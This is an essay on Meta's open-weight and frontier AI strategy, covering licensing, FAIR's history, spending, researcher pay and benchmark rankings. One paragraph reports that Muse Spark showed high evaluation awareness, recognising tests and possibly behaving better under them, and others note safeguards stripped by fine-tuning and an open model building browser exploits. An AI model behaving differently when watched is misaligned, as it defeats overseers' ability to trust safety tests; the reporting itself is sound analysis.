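The signatories do not endorse Meta or any other single developer as the leader. Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend even though they mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Because two of Meta's main competitors signed the letter, it is poor evidence that Meta is different from them.

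The wide distribution that Zuckerberg wants also doesn't depend on Meta. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models match closed ones after about four and a half months, and Chinese companies have done most of that catching up. Meta's open models are a useful American alternative for customers who can't or won't use a Chinese model, but Amazon now offers one too.

### Is it open source?

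The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, has said since 2023 that Llama does not meet it. The definition bars licences from discriminating against groups of people or fields of work. Meta banned certain uses of Llama, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a new version came out needed a separate licence. In October 2024 the Initiative added a definition for AI, under which developers must also describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

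Meta replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of modern models. It may have a point about training data, and it is at least not alone in falling short there. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information the Initiative wants. But such disclosure is possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

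The reply doesn't defend Meta's licences, which broke the ordinary rules for software before anyone argued about training data. The new licence breaks them too. Companies that sell Muse Spark Open as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, according to Riley, or $20 million a month, according to Lambert. Products have to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert thinks many developers will ignore the terms and Meta will pursue only the worst offenders, but he calls such licences an "unnecessary strategic risk" for a company trying to win developers back. He is probably right, since Meta had used a standard licence for Glimmer two months earlier.

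The definition of open source also has legal consequences. Kitson notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements if they pose no systemic risk. Meta therefore has a practical reason to want a loose definition, and the limits in Muse Spark Open's licence make it doubtful that the model would meet a strict one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

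A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but can't do this to copies that other people already have, as Meta found with the first Llama. The signatories of the July letter admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. The company says the model met the thresholds in its safety framework and had strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full report later. However, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards with further training, so the extra safety training protects ordinary users more than it stops a determined attacker. Meta recommends that developers add their own guardrails.

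There is also some doubt about how much the tests can show. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that the original Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, according to Meta's safety report on the model. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes when someone is testing it, and may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding. If a later model had the same problem, Meta could correct it in a closed model but not in the copies of an open one.

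The signatories answer that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders never see. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. This is fair, but users can remain exposed even after defenders have found and fixed a flaw. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

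Meta has a better defence of this release. GLM 5.3 was already available and is stronger than Muse Spark Open at coding, so attackers gained little when Meta added a weaker model. I find no good reply to this defence of Muse Spark Open, but only a developer that is behind can use it. If Meta built the first superintelligence, no comparable open model would exist, and releasing the weights would give attackers something entirely new. Meta's case for openness therefore weakens as it gets closer to leading, and Meta seems to accept this, since it keeps Muse Wonder closed.

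### Learning from other people's models

Zuckerberg also defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Trump administration has promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and that he says the United States can't lead if it restricts itself. The July letter's signatories also defend distillation as a common technique, but they accept that some ways of extracting value from closed models are unlawful and that the law should address them.

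Zuckerberg's principle is attractive, but it also favours whoever is behind, since the leader has the least to learn from others. Meta doesn't apply it consistently. Lambert points out that the Muse licence extends its conditions to the model's outputs, which leaves it legally unclear whether developers can use those outputs to train other models.

Zuckerberg has been more consistent about foreign models. The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals* reports that he called for open access to Chinese models. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing in August that restricting the current open-source ecosystem would be a mistake. This position puts Meta at some disadvantage, because the Chinese models compete directly with its own and often beat them. Wang is more nationalistic.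 He wants open development to stay centered in the United States, and would be pleased if Chinese developers built on Muse Spark Open.

### What FAIR achieved

Meta's other claim to trust is its research. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions more than a decade of developing and open-sourcing AI through FAIR and its product teams, and some of that work has been very useful.

The best example is PyTorch, a set of software tools for building neural networks that FAIR released in early 2017. A researcher writes an ordinary program, and PyTorch records each calculation as the program runs, then works backwards through the record to find how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. This made new designs easy to try, and OpenAI and many others adopted it. In 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia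 and AMD joined the board. Meta's engineers still benefit from PyTorch. Its *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for running Muse Spark Open and training it further.

FAIR was also strong in computer vision. Its Segment Anything model, released in 2023, traces the outline of an object that a person clicks on in a picture, often even when that kind of object was not in its training data. To build that data, the team repeatedly had people outline objects with help from an early version of the model, then retrained it on the results, until it could produce outlines by itself. They published 1.1 billion outlines along with the model. The work shows skill at building and sharing data on a large scale, and it is relevant to glasses that have to interpret what their wearer is looking at. It is weaker evidence of ability in reasoning and coding, which now determine who is at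 the frontier.

The third example is less flattering to Meta. It shows that FAIR could do first-rate science, but that Meta did not always want to keep it. FAIR researchers trained a language model on proteins by hiding some of the amino acids in each chain and having the model fill them in. To do this well, the model had to learn which parts of a protein affect each other, which the team used to predict the protein's shape. They published more than 600 million predicted structures in 2022. Meta disbanded the team the following year, and several members founded EvolutionaryScale to continue the work.

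### The cuts and LeCun's departure

In August 2025 Wang told staff that FAIR would be an "innovation engine" for MSL and that FAIR's best ideas would go into Meta's largest models. Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group that trains those models. Wang said a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility.

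Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR in 2013 and shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He wanted to build AI that learns how the physical world works, mostly from video and other sensory data. In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, he called language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence, described Wang as inexperienced in research, and predicted that more people would leave. He also said that the Llama teams had passed over FAIR's newer ideas in favour of safe, proven ones.

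LeCun has a competing company and reason to be resentful, but his last complaint is close to Bosworth's account of how Llama 3 left longer-term work short of resources. He may be wrong about language models, which have improved a great deal since he left. The Muse models are Meta's best answer to him, and they are good enough to show that he underrated Wang's team.

FAIR's work has also reached those models, as Wang said it would. Glimmer's image and video encoder follows the design of Perception Encoder, a 2025 FAIR project, according to Hugging Face. This connects the old laboratory to the new one, although the encoder is one component and FAIR no longer sets the direction.

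A research record is good evidence of what a company will do next if the people, their methods and their freedom to use them remain, but much of this has changed at Meta. FAIR researchers in Paris and elsewhere built the first Llama, and by the spring of 2025 only three of the fourteen researchers credited on its paper still worked for the company. Two of those who had left had helped to found Mistral, a French competitor. FAIR also published most of its work and let researchers choose problems that might take ten years, whereas Zuckerberg created MSL to reach the frontier in about one year. MSL's own models are therefore better evidence of what it can build than FAIR's work from 2017 or 2023.

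The record is better evidence of whether other people benefit when Meta succeeds, and PyTorch counts in Meta's favour. Meta built something its rivals needed, gave it away under a licence with almost no conditions, and then gave up control of it. It has done the first two with Muse Glimmer. But it has not offered anyone else a share of control over Muse, and PyTorch was never the product Meta was staking its future on.

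## Can money, compute and hired researchers put Meta in front?

Zuckerberg's argument that Meta's Muse can lead is mostly about scale. He made it most fully in a July 2025 interview with The Information. He argued that advertising pays for data centers, which let Meta offer each researcher more compute than rivals can. He expects this to attract the best researchers, who will build the best model, which Meta can distribute to billions of users through its apps.

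Zuckerberg also had a technical reason to think money would matter more than before. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. More attempts require more chips. Siegler quotes him as saying this could convert "very large amounts of capital" into a better service than competitors with less money could build.

### What the money buys

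Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Witman. Meta forecast $130–145 billion for 2026 and raised the lower end to $135 billion in October, Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Much of this spending goes into AI infrastructure.

Meta's two best-known data center projects are Prometheus and Hyperion. Prometheus is a group of data centers that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In its launch announcement for Muse Wonder, its latest large model, Meta said it trained the model there. Zuckerberg says Hyperion will grow to five gigawatts over several years, on a site that would be the size of a significant part of Manhattan. He didn't want to wait four years for concrete buildings, so Meta also puts servers in weatherproof tents.

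Advertising earned Meta $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). But that revenue no longer quite covers Meta's spending. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Zuckerberg had said in the 2025 interview that Meta could fund the data centers entirely from its cash flow. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June, and it plans to list its new non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investment.

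Meta is a long way from running out of money. Its operating profit for the quarter would have been $22.9 billion without a one-off charge to settle US states' claims over teenagers' mental health. But its legal troubles are getting expensive. On the day it reported these results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, more than a sixth of its capital budget for the year, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

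The argument is weaker when it compares Meta with its rivals. Gerut cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. On those figures, Meta accounted for about 18% of the total in both years. It has nearly doubled its spending without increasing its share, because its rivals' combined spending has also nearly doubled. Otto expects the total to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, and Meta would have to spend more than $210 billion to keep its share. Siegler noted in 2025 that Google also has a more varied business than Meta to fund its spending.

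### What is a researcher worth?

Zuckerberg reasoned that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to hire the "50 or 70" best researchers. The reported packages were certainly large. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, got $200 million over several years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta has disputed many of the published figures, and most recruits probably got much less, so $200 million each is a high estimate for the whole group:

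70 × $200 million = $14 billion

The researchers' pay packages total an estimated $14 billion, a tenth of the roughly $140 billion that Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. If the packages run for four years, they cost $3.5 billion a year, or 2.5% of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The researchers would cover their entire pay by making a single year's new hardware 10% more productive. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later put Meta's talent budget at $10 billion, which is not far from this estimate.

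So Zuckerberg is right that the pay is small beside the investment. The sum leaves out the $14.3 billion Scale AI deal, which would double the total, although that money also bought Meta a stake in the company. His argument also depends on these researchers achieving much more than cheaper ones would. Sam Altman, who had reason to doubt Meta's hiring, explained this reasoning to CNBC in August 2025. According to Fortune, he said companies were betting on "a handful of algorithmic ideas" and on a few people who could find them.

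Meta's offers also raised costs for rivals such as OpenAI, which can't afford higher pay as easily as Meta can. OpenAI told its staff that it was "recalibrating" pay. Its stock awards had already come to $4.4 billion in 2024, more than its revenue.

Zuckerberg insists money is not the main reason researchers join Meta. He said people he recruited used to ask how big a team they would run, but now they want "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). He claimed Meta would have more compute than any other company and "by far the most compute per researcher". He also thought people liked the chance to build a laboratory from scratch.

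This is a believable account of what researchers want, since someone who has to wait weeks for chips can't test many ideas. But a company can raise its compute per researcher by hiring fewer people. A laboratory with half its rival's compute and a quarter as many researchers has twice as much compute for each of them, yet the rival can still train a larger model and probably run more experiments in total. Meta also needs its chips to select advertisements and run Muse, and Zuckerberg promised in August 2026 to devote the significant majority of its compute to people's own goals. If he keeps that promise, most of those gigawatts will not be available to his researchers.

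### Altman and the mercenaries

Altman first complained publicly on June 17, 2025, on his brother's podcast. He said Meta had offered many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and even larger annual pay, but that "none of our best people" had accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* reported that he also criticized Meta for making guaranteed pay the reason to join.

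Meta's Andrew Bosworth told a staff meeting nine days later that "Sam is just being dishonest here," objecting that Altman had made it sound as if everyone got such an offer. He added that Altman was making counter-offers to keep people, according to *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received a $100 million signing bonus and called the story "fake news".

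These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Altman had spoken of offers to "a lot of people", while Beyer's denial covers only three people who accepted, not offers that others turned down. Siegler, who went back to the recording, was surprised by how many publications had repeated the $100 million bonus as fact. WIRED reported that Bosworth told employees Meta had offered some recruits $100 million, but as total pay rather than a signing bonus. Altman seems to have been roughly right about the size of the largest offers, but wrong or careless about their form.

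Altman returned to the subject after Zuckerberg's founding memo became public on June 30. WIRED obtained his message to OpenAI's researchers, and Nolan (2025) summarized it in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*. Altman conceded that Meta had hired "a few great people", but wrote that it had missed its top targets and "had to go quite far down their list". He expected Meta's approach to cause "very deep cultural problems". He was proud that the industry was mission-oriented and predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", a line Wilkins quoted in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*.

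Altman's message also made a moral charge, that OpenAI cares about building AGI "in a good way" while other companies treat it as a means to some other end. Zuckerberg has since given that charge some support. On Cheeky Pint in October 2026, he asked why Meta would want to build these models, and first answered that superintelligence would help it run the company better.

OpenAI is an imperfect accuser, however. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* points to its shift towards a for-profit structure and its work for the US Department of Defense, and notes that Altman hinted at higher pay in the same message. He also told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more upside than Meta's. Bosworth's point about counter-offers also applies, because people who stay for a matching offer are not obviously missionaries. In any case, researchers' salaries don't show how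 carefully they work, and a company can build something responsibly for ordinary business reasons.

Altman's prediction is easier to test. He was at least partly right about the missed targets, since Ilya Sutskever's company had turned Zuckerberg down. But Meta kept hiring after the message. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, joined later that summer. It also reports that rivals hired important people away from Meta.

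Whether the eleven researchers named in the founding memo stay is a natural test of the lab's culture, but even a full count of who remains would be hard to interpret so soon. Meta ties its stock grants to performance, and they may take longer than the usual four years to pay out in full, so anyone who leaves early can lose a large sum. A researcher still there in 2026 may be staying for love of the work or to collect the shares. Retention will be better evidence about the culture once the grants have paid out, around 2029 or later.

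### Where Muse Wonder ranks

For now, Meta's models are better evidence. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many tests into an index of general ability. Meta's scores on this index recovered quickly in 2026.

| Test date | Meta's best model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 |
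| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the third from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis appears to have made the index harder during the year, so only the rankings can be compared between rows. In October, Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

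These results count heavily against Altman. Meta had released nothing competitive when he wrote his message, and within sixteen months the team it hired had a model that beat OpenAI's best on this index. Anthropic, which describes itself as a company with a safety mission, stayed ahead of both. Altman could cite that in reply, though it would be an odd defence for the head of OpenAI to make.

Meta didn't keep its place for long. On November 18, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Google's new model third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That made Meta fourth at best, five weeks after launching Muse Wonder. The ordinary version of Muse Wonder, which developers can build on, scored 44 that month in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta offers the stronger Muse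 Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code.

It is therefore fair to call Muse Wonder "frontier-class" if the term means close to the best. Meta also claims that the two models lead on tasks for personal and professional agents, which matter more to its plans than general ability. An agent that remembers what its user wants and keeps working until a task is done may be more useful than a slightly cleverer one. But fourth place is not enough to support Meta's argument that it should be the first to reach superintelligence.

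### Ideas or compute?

Meta's own results give some support to the argument from scale. Its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks they had trained the models for in the final stage of development and on tasks they had not. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more time to reason, but Muse Wonder Full did better on them than the Spark results would predict from its score on the familiar tasks. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger, stronger base model, which it could build because it had more compute. Doing well on unfamiliar tasks is valuable in a personal agent, since no developer can train for everything people will ask.

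Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more compute, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated, and some of those models advanced the frontier. If Kaplan is right, the company with the largest data centers won't necessarily have the best model.

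Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. This partly supports Zuckerberg's argument, since a company needs good researchers with plenty of compute to find new methods, and the pay may therefore be well spent. But a big budget can't make up for lacking those methods, and a company that buys them by hiring people may not keep its lead, since Zuckerberg himself says that rivals copy innovations within months.

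The balance could change again if AI takes over the research. Wang predicted in November 2026 that models would be intelligent enough to automate all of it. The number of researchers a company had would then depend mainly on how many copies of a model it could run, and Meta's data centers would be worth more than its $200 million recruits. But Google also has enormous data centers, and the company with the best model would have the best automated researchers from the start. Meta did not have the best model on the November ranking, so Wang's forecast is more a reason for it to hurry than to expect to win.

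### Getting it to billions of people

Meta's strongest advantage should be at the last step. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps every day in September 2026. The Muse app launched that month and soon became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store. Witman cites estimates of more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21.

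This is a fast start for an agent that asks for access to people's email and calendars, particularly from a company with Meta's reputation. But people who open accounts may not use the agent regularly, and Meta has not yet shown that it can afford to give everyone one. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on the October call that he planned to make Muse's use of compute ten times more efficient within a year, and expected large profits within several years. A billion users would be 100 times the current 10 million, so even with the tenfold improvement, Muse would need ten times as much compute as it uses now, assuming that each person used it as much as today's users do.

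Cheaper models could help more than bigger data centers. In November Meta released Muse Ember, which costs $0.14 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, against $6.95 for Muse Wonder. Ember scored eight points lower overall but matched Muse Wonder on a test of automating work. It also declined to answer 64% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, which is better than making things up but would be frustrating in an assistant. Meta plans to bring Muse Wonder to paying subscribers of the Muse app first and use it to develop specialized models for everyone else, so most people would get something well short of Meta's best, at least for a while.

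### What if it doesn't pay?

Investors have been nervous about the spending all year. Otto wrote before the October results that they still wanted to know how it would produce returns. Meta's shares rose after the results, but Phillips (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Collected Nearly $2 Billion in Dividends From the Stock* that by late November they were 23% below their September high. Share prices fall for many reasons, so this drop doesn't show that investors have given up on Muse.

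People inside Meta had similar worries. Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 the company was about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models. He said he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang said that Susan Li, the finance chief, took him aside several times to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

The models turned out well enough that Li's fears have not come true, but they have not yet earned back the money spent on them. Meta has to keep spending at this rate or faster to stay level with Google. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can keep spending even if other shareholders lose patience.
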